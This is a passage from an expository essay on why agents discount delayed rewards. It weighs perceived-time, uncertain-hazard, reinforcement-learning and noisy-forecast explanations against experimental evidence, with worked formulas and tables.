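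A line with two fixed ends might make people mark the longer periods closer together, so Kim and Zauberman repeated the test without an upper limit. They showed 66 students twelve periods, from 3 to 36 months, in random order. For each period, the students lengthened a bar on a screen until it matched how long the period felt, and they could scroll sideways if the bar outgrew the screen. They then imagined having a $75 gift certificate and said how much they would want in exchange for waiting each of those periods.

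The answers fitted the formula T = 1.05t^0.72, with time in months, better than a straight line. By this formula, three years feel about six times as long as three months, instead of twelve (own calculation). The average discount rates were as follows:

| Delay | Annual rate in calendar time | Annual rate in perceived time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 119% | 75% |
| 12 months | 63% | 59% |
| 24 months | 49% | 54% |
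| 36 months | 41% | 53% |

Perceived time accounts for much of the decline but not all of it, because the perceived rate still fell substantially, from 75% to 53%. Kim and Zauberman compared each period with the next longer one and found that the calendar rate fell significantly in six of the eleven comparisons and the perceived rate in only two. However, comparing neighbouring periods is a weak way to detect a gradual decline.

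The order of the tasks may also have mattered, because the students judged all twelve durations before they named any prices. Ebert and Prelec (2007), in *The Fragility of Time*, found that people attend too little to delays when they value future rewards, and that this is easy to change. Showing people several delays side by side, telling them to attend to time, and giving them a visual cue for duration each made their valuations more sensitive to delay. Stretching a bar to judge twelve durations could have had a similar effect on the students' prices.

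Individual differences fitted the theory, though weakly. Students discounted more hyperbolically if they compressed the longer periods more, or if all periods seemed longer to them. Each correlation was slightly below 0.3 in size, so each accounted for less than a tenth of the variation between students.

For the asymptotic shape, it matters a great deal that Kim and Zauberman fitted a power function and Takahashi assumed a logarithm. Exponential discounting over t^0.72 gives the weight e^(−ct^0.72). Its discount rate falls with delay, as a hyperbola's does, but the weight eventually drops faster than any power law. Kim and Zauberman also fitted the hyperbola 1/(1 + 0.72t) to the same students' choices, with t in years. (That both formulas contain 0.72 is a coincidence.) Here are the two functions with c chosen so that they agree at one year:

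| Delay | Hyperbola | Exponential over t^0.72 (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 1 year | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 3 years | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 30 years | 0.044 | 0.002 |

Within the three years that the students considered, the two functions are almost the same, but at thirty years the hyperbolic weight is more than twenty times larger. By the area argument, the hyperbola implies a learner whose predictive information grows logarithmically, while the other function implies one whose predictive information levels off. Choices over three years aren't enough to determine which of these describes people in the long run.

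Comparing whole models doesn't decide between logarithmic and power-law time either. Takahashi, Oono and Radford (2008), in *Psychophysics of time perception and intertemporal choice models*, tested discount functions with each. According to a review by Lucci (2013), *Time, Self, and Intertemporal Choice*, both kinds fitted people's choices better than the plain exponential and the simple hyperbola.

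### Changing how long a delay feels

Correlations don't show whether perceived time affects choices or only varies with them, so some experimenters tried to change perceived time. In Kim (2010), *Understanding Anticipatory Time Perception in Consumers' Time-Related Decisions*, four sets of experiments altered how long future periods seemed, using arousing pictures, the tempo of sounds, distances on a map and beliefs about life span. In each set, people's impatience changed too. In the experiments with pictures, heterosexual men rated photographs of either lingerie models or landscapes. Those who saw the models judged all future periods to be longer and discounted more steeply, but their perception of time was no more curved.

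In the preliminary paper *How did it get so late so soon?*, Park and Capra (2017) played a metronome to 138 people at 55, 60 or 65 beats per minute and measured their discount rates before and after. Faster beats raised the rates by 8.3% on average, which supports a link between perceived time and patience. Some people compressed future time, while others stretched it, so that longer delays seemed disproportionately long. The stretching fits Takahashi's account poorly, because exponential discounting over stretched time gives a discount rate that rises with delay, whereas the hyperbolic rate falls.

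Lucci describes similar evidence from an experiment by Kan Takeuchi, whose first delays were about three weeks, shorter than Thaler's. People's impatience increased over the first days and then decreased. A logarithm compresses time from the start, so it can't produce the early increase.

Jang and Urminsky, in *Cross-Period Impatience*, explain inconsistent choices differently. They found such choices reliably only when they postponed both options by a long time, such as months, and they attributed the pattern to the way people divide the future into financial periods. A smooth hyperbola could also produce little inconsistency over short postponements if its discount rate fell slowly. In Kim and Zauberman's fitted hyperbola, the rate falls by only about 6% in the first month (own calculation). But if people's patience changes at the boundaries between periods, no smooth function of delay,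 logarithmic or otherwise, describes their choices.

### Whether people count time in bits

Ortega and Tishby could reply that none of these experiments measured predictive information. The length of a bar records how long a period feels, and nobody has shown that this feeling follows the number of bits a person's past supplies about that period. There is some evidence that it doesn't. *Nailing down the perceptual explanation of the date-delay effect in temporal discounting* (Bröder and Krauß, 2026) discusses two small experiments, with 28 and 108 participants, in which people judged a period to be shorter when told its end date than when told its length. Replacing "in three months" with a date hardly changes what a person has learned about the next three months.

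This is a fair defence, but it also removes the evidence for their suggestion. If calendar time can't stand in for bits, then a hyperbola over calendar time provides no support for nonparametric memory until someone works out how many bits a given delay contains. (A calendar-time hyperbola may not come from memory at all, since an unknown risk of losing the reward can produce one too.)

If a person's weights follow the fitted nonparametric function, z^(−0.367), and also fall as 1/t in calendar time, then the number of turns, z, must grow as t^2.72. Each doubling of the delay would multiply the number of turns by 6.6 and the number of bits by 3.3 (own calculation). Turns would have to come ever faster the further ahead the person looked, and subjective time would have to expand with distance, whereas most of the experiments found that it contracts.

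The suggestion also fails if we treat the bar as a measure of bits. Kim and Zauberman found a roughly constant discount rate over perceived time, at least beyond the first few months. A constant rate over perceived time means exponential discounting in that time, which Ortega and Tishby assign to the parametric agent.

The psychological theory and Ortega and Tishby's model also make different predictions about what happens when every delay feels longer by the same factor. In the psychological theory, people discount at a fixed rate per unit of perceived time, so they should become less patient, as Kim's participants did after seeing the pictures. In Ortega and Tishby's model, multiplying the predictive information by a constant multiplies every weight by that constant, so the relative weights of early and late rewards stay the same (own calculation). Kim's result is therefore better evidence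 for Takahashi's kind of explanation, in which people have a real preference for earlier rewards and misjudge the delay, than for one in which the discounting comes from the clock itself.

The evidence on dopamine is less clear. Ortega and Tishby support their model with studies in which dopamine lengthened perceived durations and made people less impulsive, while Takahashi cites studies that link dopaminergic drugs to steeper discounting. The two groups of studies tested different people and gave them different treatments, so they don't directly contradict each other, but neither group measured how much the participants had learned.

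One advantage of language models as subjects is that researchers can read off the probabilities they assign. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, offered them choices between smaller sums of money sooner and larger sums later, and found that a hyperbola closely fitted the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o. But these models learn to predict text that people wrote, which includes many human choices between early and late rewards and discussions of hyperbolic discounting. A model that imitates this text well will reproduce a human discount curve regardless of how its own predictive information grows.

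## An agent that does not know its risk of losing the reward

An agent's discount function can also come from its beliefs about the risk that a promised reward never arrives. This explanation is older and simpler than the one based on predictive information. Sozou (1998) argued in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* that an agent with no preference for early rewards can discount hyperbolically if it believes this risk is constant but doesn't know how large it is. The discount function is exactly hyperbolic only under a particular prior over the possible risks. With other priors, the same agent discounts exponentially in the long run or eventually stops discounting.

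### From a hazard rate to a discount function

The hazard rate λ is the chance per unit of time that a reward disappears, given that it has survived so far. If λ is constant and known, the reward survives until time t with probability e^(−λt). A risk-neutral agent, which values a gamble at its average payout, therefore discounts exponentially at the rate λ, like the earlier agent that saw a 10% chance of loss each day. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the example of a creditor, who should charge interest in line with the debtor's chance of default.

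If the agent doesn't know λ, it averages the survival chance over its prior p(λ):

D(t) = ∫ p(λ) e^(−λt) dλ.

Sozou used the prior p(λ) = (1/k)e^(−λ/k), which has a mean of k and makes high hazards less likely than low ones. Multiplying this by e^(−λt) gives (1/k)e^(−λ(t + 1/k)). Since the integral of e^(−cλ) from zero to infinity is 1/c, the result is

D(t) = (1/k) × 1/(t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt).

This is the strict hyperbola, and its constant k is the agent's average estimate of the hazard.

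The discount rate falls because the reward's survival is evidence that the hazard is low. After the reward has survived for time t, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by e^(−λt). The posterior has the same form as the prior, but its mean is k/(1+kt), which is also the hyperbola's discount rate at delay t. The agent can take this into account in advance, as people do when they expect that the stranger's promise, if it holds for 365 days, will hold for one more.

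In a version with separate periods, the unknown is γ, the chance of surviving one period. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the weight on a reward t periods away is

∫₀¹ γ^t dγ = 1/(t+1),

or 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The parametric agent would make the same calculation for an arm that never loses. It gives t wins in a row a probability of 1/(t+1), and after seeing them it expects another win with probability (t+1)/(t+2). The hyperbola has a different meaning here, however. In Ortega and Tishby's model, the weight measures how much one more turn would teach the agent, while in Sozou's it is simply the chance of getting the reward.

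### Why the smallest hazards matter most

The Gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(α−1)e^(−βλ), includes Sozou's prior as the case α = 1. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, used it to get a wider family of discount functions. Averaging e^(−λt) over this prior replaces β with β + t in the integral, which gives

D(t) = (β/(β+t))^α.

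The mean hazard is α/β at first and α/(β+t) after the reward has survived for a time t. At long delays, the weight falls as the power law t^(−α). The next table keeps the mean hazard at 0.1 per day and changes only α:

| Prior over the hazard | Weight at 10 days | Weight at 100 days | Weight at 1,000 days (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma, α = 1/2 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Gamma, α = 1 (Sozou) | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
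| Gamma, α = 2 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.0004 |
| Gamma, α = 10 | 0.39 | 0.001 | 4 × 10^(−11) |
| Hazard known to be 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.00005 | 4 × 10^(−44) |

A larger α concentrates the prior around its mean and leaves less probability near zero. By delay t, a reward has almost certainly disappeared if its hazard is far above 1/t and almost certainly survived if its hazard is far below 1/t. The weight is therefore roughly proportional to the prior probability of a hazard below 1/t. If that probability shrinks as t^(−α), so does the weight (own calculation).

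The rest of the prior hardly affects long-run discounting. A uniform prior between 0 and k, which rules out every hazard above k, gives the weight (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt). At long delays this is close to 1/(kt), as it is for Sozou's prior, because both priors have a density of 1/k at zero.

Now suppose that the agent considers only two hazards, 0.10 and 0.01 per day, and thinks them equally likely. The weight is ½(e^(−0.10t) + e^(−0.01t)):

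| Delay in days | Probability that the hazard is 0.10, if the reward has survived | Discount rate per day | Weight (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.055 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.036 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.18 |

The discount rate starts at the average hazard, falls towards the lower one and then stays there. If the agent had discounted at the average hazard of 0.055 throughout, it would have given a reward at 100 days a weight of 0.004, about 45 times smaller than the weight it actually gives.

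The same happens with any prior whose lowest possible hazard, m, is above zero. Every survival chance in the average contains the factor e^(−mt). With that factor divided out, the average falls at a rate that approaches zero, so the discount rate approaches m. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2016) credits the economist Martin Weitzman with a more general version. If the possible discount rates change over time but each approaches a limit, the discount rate for the average approaches the lowest of those limits.

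If the agent gives some probability to a hazard of exactly zero, the weight it puts on a future reward never falls below that probability. Replacing 0.01 with 0 in the example gives a weight of ½(1 + e^(−0.10t)), which levels off at a half, so the agent weights all sufficiently distant dates almost equally.

A small change to the model class can change the asymptotic shape of the discount function. Sozou's prior with a mean of 0.1 per day gives the discount function 1/(1+0.1t). Removing all hazards below 0.001 per day, which together had a probability of only 1%, changes it to e^(−0.001t)/(1+0.1t). At 100 days, this lowers the weight from 0.091 to 0.082, a difference that would be hard to detect in an experiment. At 10,000 days, it makes the weight 22,000 times smaller (own calculation).

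The number of hypotheses matters much less here than in Ortega and Tishby's model. For example, an agent with infinitely many possible hazards, all above 0.01, discounts exponentially in the long run, while an agent with only two, one of which is zero, eventually stops discounting.

A constant rate of pure time preference has the same long-run effect as a minimum hazard. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) extend the uncertain-hazard theory to promises that people don't find fully credible, and treat this doubt as an addition to pure time preference. If the pure rate is a constant ρ, Sozou's weight becomes e^(−ρt)/(1+kt), which is exponential in the long run for any ρ > 0 (own calculation). The power-law tail therefore requires an agent that has no constant pure time preference and considers hazards arbitrarily close to zero.

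### Mixing other discount functions

Averaging exponentials with different rates always produces a falling discount rate. The rate at any delay is the agent's expected hazard, given survival until then. It falls at a speed equal to the variance of the agent's beliefs about the hazard (own calculation), so it keeps falling as long as the agent is uncertain.

The same mathematics applies when a group averages its members' discount functions. Anchugina and colleagues take an example from Jackson and Yariv in which a couple, Constantine and Patience, choose together. Constantine multiplies value by 0.5 for each day of delay and Patience by 0.8. Ten units of satisfaction each today are worth 20 to the couple, and fifteen each tomorrow are worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8), or 19.5, so they take the ten. If both options come a day later, the values are 13 and 13.35, so they wait for the fifteen. A single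 agent would make the same choices if it thought the daily survival chance was equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.8.

In a mixture of exponentials, the lowest rate eventually dominates because the ratio between its weight and the others grows without limit, but in a mixture of hyperbolas every value of k continues to affect the average. Suppose an agent isn't sure whether k in 1/(1+kt) is 0.10 or 0.01, perhaps because it can't decide between two of Sozou's priors. The two hyperbolas approach 10/t and 100/t, so their ratio settles at ten. If the two values are equally likely, the average approaches 55/t, the tail of a hyperbola with k = 1/55, or about 0.018 (own calculation). Anchugina and colleagues proved that the limit is always the harmonic mean of the possible values of k, weighted by their probabilities.

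### Simulated agents that face random hazards

Fedus and colleagues built this kind of discounting into reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. These programs usually rely on the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a situation equal to the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next situation. The equation only works if γ is the same at every step, so it can't be applied directly to hyperbolic discounting.

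Their solution, published in 2019, was to learn values for many discount factors at once and combine them. They used the identity

1/(1+kt) = ∫₀¹ w(γ) γ^t dγ, with w(γ) = (1/k) γ^(1/k − 1),

which is Sozou's average written in terms of survival chances instead of hazards. A computer can't learn infinitely many values, so they chose a limited set of discount factors, with more of them close to 1, and replaced the integral with a weighted sum.

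A finite mixture of exponentials eventually falls at the rate of its slowest-decaying one, so the approximation doesn't match the hyperbola's tail. If the largest discount factor were 0.99, the agent's discount rate could not fall below about 1% per step (own calculation).

They tested the method in Pathworld, an environment where the agent chooses once between several paths. Path i is i² steps long and ends with a reward of i. At the start of each episode, the simulation draws a hidden hazard from Sozou's prior with k = 0.05, and the agent may die at any step before it reaches the reward. The average value of a path is therefore i/(1 + 0.05i²). The fourth and fifth paths tie for best at 2.22, while a tenth path, 100 steps long, would be worth 1.67 (own calculation).

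The combined values were very close to the true ones, with an average squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for agents with a single discount factor. One of these agents, with γ at 0.975, chose a best path, but it valued the fourth path at 2.67 and would have valued the tenth at 0.80 (own calculation). It could therefore have chosen badly if the best paths had been closed.

The hyperbolic agent's advantage shrank when its prior was wrong. Fedus and colleagues set k to half, twice and four times its true value, and the error rose to 0.814, 0.493 and 1.281 respectively. They concluded that hyperbolic discounting was still more reliable than exponential discounting, but the best single exponential had a lower error than the agents with half and four times the true k. When the hazards came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235 and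 the best exponential agent's was 0.266.

They also added the method to Rainbow, a program that plays Atari video games, and its scores improved in 14 of 19 games. They then built a version that learned values for many discount factors but acted on only one of them. It did about equally well, so the improvement came from learning about several time horizons, and acting on hyperbolic values made no significant difference. This fits their theory that hyperbolic discounting should help when the hazard is unknown and varies, since the games contain little hazard of that kind.

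Pathworld mainly confirms that the approximation works. The agent makes its only decision at the start, so it cannot use what it learns by surviving. Schultheis and colleagues criticised the method because its values and policy stay the same over time. An agent that had survived a hundred steps would choose as if it had just begun.

Their own agents keep track of the time they have survived. With a Gamma prior, this is all an agent needs, because its expected hazard is always α/(β+t). They simulated two tasks in which a process with a hidden hazard could end at any moment. In one, the agent either spends its income for an immediate reward or invests it for later interest. It spends at first, when the process may be about to end, and starts investing once it has survived long enough to expect a low hazard. In the other, the agent moves along a line with a small reward nearby and a larger one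 far away on the other side. It collects the small reward for a while and then sets out for the large one. Agents that discounted exponentially never changed their behaviour in this way. (A change that the agent can foresee from the start need not be a reversal of its plans.)

Schultheis and colleagues also proved that a never-ending stream of rewards has a finite value only if α is greater than 1, provided that the rewards stay between two positive limits. Sozou's prior has α = 1, so it just fails this condition. With k at 0.1 per day, a reward of 1 per day is worth about 24 over the first 100 days and 69 over the first 10,000, and the total grows without limit (own calculation). The agent expects the stream to end, but its expected duration is infinite because the prior makes very low hazards too likely. The agent therefore can't choose between two endless streams by comparing their total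 values. Fedus and colleagues avoided the problem by considering only episodes with finite total values.

The same researchers developed a method for estimating α and β from when an agent changes its behaviour. On simulated data, it mostly pointed towards the true values. An estimate of α from human choices would also estimate the power law's exponent only if people's beliefs follow a Gamma distribution all the way down to zero. The example of the prior without its lowest 1% shows that a short experiment can't check this.

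### What people believe about delayed rewards

Sozou's theory can explain human discounting only if people believe that the chance of receiving a reward falls hyperbolically with delay and value the reward in proportion to that chance. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* (Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa, 2007) tested both assumptions on 31 students in Tokyo. The students chose between smaller sums now and 1,000 yen after delays of one week to 25 years. They then estimated, as a percentage, how sure they were of getting the money after each delay.

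A hyperbola fitted these estimates better than an exponential. Students whose estimates fell faster with delay tended to discount more steeply (correlation 0.47). But Takahashi and colleagues also calculated how strongly each student marked down the delayed money for a given level of doubt, and this didn't correlate significantly with the student's discount rate. They concluded that discounting doesn't come from uncertainty alone and that impatience probably plays a part.

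The size of the effects is a further problem for the theory. By the median rates in the paper, the chance of receiving the money falls to about 66% after a year, but its value falls only to about 850 yen (own calculation). In a separate task, the students valued explicit gambles at about their average payout. If they had valued the delayed money the same way, using their own stated odds, they would have put it at about 660 yen. Their doubts implied steeper discounting than they showed, so they can't have fully applied those doubts when they chose. The money was hypothetical, which may have made the doubts easier to ignore.

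The hyperbolic estimates don't prove that the students had a range of hazards in mind, either. Takahashi and colleagues point out that one known hazard would produce a similar curve if people perceived time logarithmically.

Luhmann and Bixter (2014), in *Subjective Hazard Rates Rationalize “Irrational” Temporal Preferences*, objected that the students in Tokyo had estimated their chances after making their choices and had been told to think back to those choices, which could have created the correlation. Luhmann and Bixter instead asked 42 American students about everyday situations, such as an open place on a college course, a film still showing or a coupon still valid. The students judged how likely each situation was to last for a further period, given how long it had already lasted. If the hazard were constant and known, the past duration would be irrelevant.

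On average, the students gave a probability of 0.44 when they had no information about the past, and 0.48, 0.50 and 0.53 after short, medium and long durations. They believed that survival lowers the hazard, but only slightly. An agent with a uniform prior over the weekly survival chance would raise its estimate from 1/2 to 13/14 after twelve weeks of survival (own calculation). The students' answers fit both an uncertain but constant hazard, as in Sozou's theory, and a hazard that really falls with time.

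Luhmann and Bixter then compared these beliefs with the same students' choices about money. Students whose judged hazards fell more sharply also departed further from exponential discounting, with a correlation of 0.37. The overall level of hazard a student perceived was not significantly related to how steeply the student discounted. Beliefs about risk may therefore help explain why discount rates fall, but this study provides no evidence that they explain how high the rates are.

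In another experiment, Bixter and Luhmann offered people $16 immediately or $44 in twelve days, and then changed the later payment to an 85% chance of $44. Other people saw the risk first and the delay second. Both groups ended up with the same two options, but those who had seen the delay first were more likely to accept the risky, delayed payment. The researchers argue that a delay already makes people think of risk, so stating a risk afterwards has less effect.

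### Whether the hazards are large enough

Death, the most obvious hazard, is far too rare to explain human discounting. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) note in *Why wait?* that mortality alone predicts discount rates 10 to 100 times lower than those of people and animals. The gap can be even larger for students. The mortality curve in one of their examples gives a twenty-year-old a hazard of about 0.0006 per year. The hyperbola that Kim and Zauberman fitted to their students' choices would require an average hazard of 0.72 per year, more than a thousand times as high (own calculation).

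Uncertainty about the hazard doesn't close this gap. In Sozou's model, the discount rate starts at the average hazard and can only fall as the delay grows. Averaging over hazards can explain why people become more patient at longer delays, but steep discounting at short delays still requires a high average hazard.

Tannira and Bettencourt reply that mortality is only one of many reasons not to wait. The reward may spoil, something may interrupt the wait, or the person who promised the reward may fail to deliver it. The students in Tokyo put their chance of receiving their money after a year at only about 60%, so doubts about payment can be large enough, though it is unclear how much people act on them.

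Other parts of their reply concern how the reward grows rather than how likely it is to disappear. In their model, an agent should wait as long as the reward grows faster than the agent discounts it, so slow growth and steep discounting lead to the same choice. Waiting also has drawbacks, such as missing other opportunities. When growth is unpredictable, a risk-averse agent subtracts ησ²/2 from the growth rate, where σ is the volatility and η measures risk aversion. With η at 2 and a volatility of 20% a year, the agent subtracts 4% a year. For someone whose resources are only a tenth above what they need to survive, their formula for risk aversion raises η to 22, and the amount subtracted rises to 44% a year (own calculation, treating η as constant over a short wait).

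So steep discounting among very poor people could be a reasonable response to their circumstances. It is less clear whether this explains steep discounting among students choosing between a gift certificate now and a larger one later. Tannira and Bettencourt list possible causes but don't measure how much each contributes. They call for experiments that vary a reward's growth and its hazards separately, and they consider it an open question how people estimate either from experience.

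A constant subtraction for volatility, or a known minimum risk of losing the reward, adds the same amount to the effective discount rate at every delay, so it turns a power-law tail into an exponential one, just as constant impatience does. Mortality has an even stronger effect because it rises with age. In Tannira and Bettencourt's example, it reaches about 4% a year at 85 and continues to grow exponentially (own calculation). If people must be alive to enjoy a reward, the weight they give it eventually falls faster than any exponential, whatever they believe about the other hazards.

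## An agent whose forecasts grow noisier with distance

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) describes an agent that can only estimate how much a future reward will be worth to it. Gabaix and Laibson assume that these estimates get less accurate as the delay grows. A sensible agent relies less on less accurate estimates, so distant rewards affect its choices less. An observer could mistake this for impatience, but the agent has no preference for early rewards and, unlike Sozou's agent, does not doubt that a promised reward will arrive.

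### Shrinking a noisy estimate

Let u be the true value of a future event. The agent's prior for u is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². It then imagines the event and gets a signal s, which equals u plus random noise. The noise averages zero, so the signal is unbiased, and its variance at delay t is V(t). By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of each value u is proportional to

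exp[−(u − μ)²/(2σ²) − (s − u)²/(2V(t))].

This is another normal distribution. Its mean is at its peak, where (u − μ)/σ² = (s − u)/V(t). Solving for u gives the agent's estimate:

μ + D(t) × (s − μ), with D(t) = 1/(1 + V(t)/σ²).

If the prior mean is zero, the estimate is D(t) × s. The noise cancels out over many such choices, so the average estimate is D(t) × u, and D(t) acts as a discount function. If the noise variance grows in proportion to the delay, then V(t)/σ² = αt and D(t) = 1/(1+αt), the strict hyperbola.

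Suppose the prior variance is 400 and the noise variance grows by 40 a day, so α is 0.1. The agent can have 30 now or 45 in ten days. At ten days the noise variance is also 400, so the weight is 1/2 and the average estimate of the later reward is 22.5. An agent with a built-in weight of 1/2 and no noise would always take the 30. The noisy agent usually takes it too, but waits whenever its signal is above 60. The signal has a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 20, so this happens 23% of the time (own calculation).

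Gabaix and Laibson proved that if the agent sees immediate rewards without noise, a researcher who attributed this variation to random errors in choice would infer that D(t) is the agent's discount function, even though the agent doesn't have that preference.

### When the prior mean is not zero

The agent discounts towards its prior mean, which need not be zero. Gabaix and Laibson give an example with a prior mean of 1 and α at 0.1:

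| True value of the event | Average estimate now | At delay 10 (own calculation) | At delay 100 (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.18 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.82 |

The event worth 1/2 gains value with distance, and the unpleasant event eventually looks attractive, so no single discount function D(t), multiplied by the true value, could describe all three rows.

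They defend a prior mean near zero by arguing that good and bad events are both common, that even a pleasant event takes time from something else, and that people may judge events relative to what they expected. These reasons are plausible for life in general but less convincing for experiments in which every offer is a gain, because a participant who notices this should have a positive prior mean.

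### The growth of the noise determines the tail

Once the noise variance is much larger than the prior variance, D(t) is close to σ²/V(t). The weight therefore falls as fast as the noise variance grows. If the variance grows as t^p, the weight falls as t^(−p). If it grows exponentially, so does the weight's decline, and if it levels off, the weight stops falling. The next table compares five kinds of growth, with constants chosen so that every weight is 0.50 at ten days (own calculation):

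| Growth of the noise variance | 1 day | 10 days | 100 days | 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of the delay | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Proportional to the delay | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Square of the delay | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Exponential, V/σ² = 2^(t/10) − 1 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 8 × 10^(−31) |
| Levels off at four times the prior variance | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

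The proportional, exponential and bounded cases are almost the same over the first ten days, but at long delays they lead to a power law, an exponential and a floor, respectively. The theory's main weakness as an account of long-run discounting is that it derives the shape of D(t) from that of V(t), which nobody has measured at long delays.

Gabaix and Laibson consider it natural for the noise variance to grow at a constant or slowing rate, and either is enough for the discount rate to keep falling as the delay grows. They point out that the variance of forecast errors grows this way for many common random processes. In a random walk, for example, a value changes by an independent random step each day, so each extra day adds the same amount to the variance of the forecast error. They call the assumptions needed for exponential discounting "heroic", because the noise variance would have to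 grow exponentially.

But the variance of a forecast error differs from the variance of noise in an unbiased signal, and an ordinary process leads to exponential discounting. Suppose a quantity averages zero, and each day it keeps 90% of its value and receives an independent, normally distributed shock just large enough to keep its overall variance constant. An agent that knows today's value, x, forecasts 0.9^t × x for day t. The process has the same statistics when run backwards, so if the quantity turns out to be u on day t, today's value was 0.9^t × u on average. The average forecast was therefore 0.9^t × 0.9^t × u, or 0.81^t × u. The weight on u, 0.81^t, declines exactly exponentially with t, although the variance of the forecast error levels off. The same calculation for a random walk gives a hyperbola (own calculation).

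So the as-if discount function could be exponential for things that tend to return to normal and hyperbolic for things that change permanently. Gabaix and Laibson could fairly reply that their noise comes from the agent's imagination, not from changes in the world. But then the behaviour of random processes is poor evidence for how the noise grows.

A second version of their model replaces the noise with missing detail. The value of a future event is the sum of N building blocks, and the agent imagines only n of them. When the true value rises by one unit, the agent's average estimate rises by n/N, so D(t) = n/N. For example, an event might have 100 blocks, with each block taking t steps to imagine t periods ahead. An agent that can take 200 steps in total can imagine all 100 blocks of an event up to two periods away, but only 20 at ten periods and two at a hundred. From the second period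 on, D(t) = 2/t (own calculation).

The shape of this agent's discounting depends on how the effort of imagining a block varies with distance. Gabaix and Laibson show that effort that rises exponentially with distance can lead to exponential discounting, while effort unrelated to distance gives all future rewards the same reduced weight. They acknowledge that they have no evidence on how this effort varies with distance.

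### Experience and effort

Anything that improves an agent's forecasts should make it look more patient. If the agent imagines an event four times independently and averages the results, the noise variance falls to a quarter. In the example where α is 0.1, this raises the weight at ten days from 0.50 to 0.80 (own calculation). Gabaix and Laibson therefore predict less discounting among people who are more intelligent, know the subject better or spend longer on the decision. The two also expect the same person to look patient in one area of life and impatient in another, because forecasting skill varies between areas.

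Some of the evidence they cite comes from experiments. Alex Imas, Michael Kuhn and Vera Mironova asked people to divide a task between the present and a later date, and those who had to wait an hour before deciding chose more patiently. Tommy Blanchard and Benjamin Hayden found that monkeys were far more patient when a choice resembled foraging than when they were simply offered a reward now or later. The correlation between intelligence scores and patience is weaker evidence, since it could have many other causes.

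However, experience can also narrow the prior, which reduces patience. With a noise variance of 400, a fall in the prior variance from 400 to 100 lowers the weight on the signal from 0.50 to 0.20 (own calculation). Someone who has learned that nearly all potholes are small will ignore a distant one that looks large. Gabaix and Laibson use such a driver as an example of a rational mistake. Hitting the pothole would mean a loss of 4 and avoiding it a loss of 2, but the driver estimates the loss from hitting it at 1.3 on average and stays on course. The prediction that experience increases patience therefore holds only if the signal improves enough to outweigh any narrowing of the prior.

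The effect of experience could still help researchers separate the possible causes of discounting. Gabaix and Laibson argue that practice at forecasting shouldn't change a real preference for early rewards. Experience with a debtor could make a lender more or less trusting, so it could decrease or increase discounting caused by risk. Researchers can also measure this risk by asking people how sure they are of being paid, as Takahashi and colleagues did in Tokyo.

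In a student thesis, *Cognitive Load and Discounting*, Chen (2021) tested the model by adding to people's mental load while they chose. They were more impatient about gains than about losses, and the load widened the difference. With a prior mean of zero, the model gives gains and losses the same weight, so it can't explain this result. A negative prior mean would explain both the difference and its increase under load (own calculation), but having to choose the prior mean after seeing the data weakens the support for the model.

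### Paying for precision

People tend to discount large rewards less steeply than small ones, a pattern called the magnitude effect. The basic model doesn't predict this because α is the same for every reward. *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice* (Gershman and Bhui, 2020) proposed that people can simulate the future more precisely with more effort, and that larger rewards are worth more effort.

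They measure precision in bits. A signal with noise variance V(t) provides

½ log₂(1 + σ²/V(t)) bits

about the reward's value. They assume that the agent devotes ½ log₂(1 + βr/t) bits to a reward of size r at delay t, where β measures how strongly the prospect of reward increases effort. Setting the two expressions equal gives V(t)/σ² = t/(βr), so the weight is

D(t) = 1/(1 + t/(βr)).

This is a hyperbola with k = 1/(βr). If β is half a day per dollar, a reward of $20 in thirty days gets 0.21 bits and a weight of 0.25, while $200 at the same delay gets 1.06 bits and a weight of 0.77 (own calculation).

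Gershman and Bhui describe the resulting noise as optimal, but the hyperbola comes from their assumption about how many bits the agent uses. The weight equals 1 − 2^(−2b) for any number of bits b, so allocating bits differently across delays gives a different discount function. If each bit carries a penalty proportional to the delay, and the agent chooses b to minimise the sum of the total penalty and its average squared error, the weight falls linearly with delay and reaches zero at a finite delay, beyond which simulation is not worthwhile (own calculation).

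The more distinctive prediction is that choices should become more consistent, as well as more patient, as the reward gets larger, because simulations become more precise. The increase in consistency requires βr to be greater than the delay, which means that the later reward must keep more than half its weight.

### Tests of the link between variability and patience

Gershman and Bhui first reanalysed answers that Ian Ballard and colleagues had collected from 1,382 people. Each person imagined receiving an immediate sum between $20 and $2,000, and stated how much they would want in a month instead. Some also had to justify their answer in two or three sentences. The measured discount rates were lower for larger sums and when people had to justify their answers, and justification made less difference for larger sums. The spread of the discount rates followed the same pattern.

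All of this agrees with the theory, but the evidence on variability is indirect. Each person answered only once, so the spread reflects differences between people as well as noise in their decisions. The spread would also tend to shrink as the average discount rate fell, because discount rates are rarely negative and have less room to vary when their average is close to zero.

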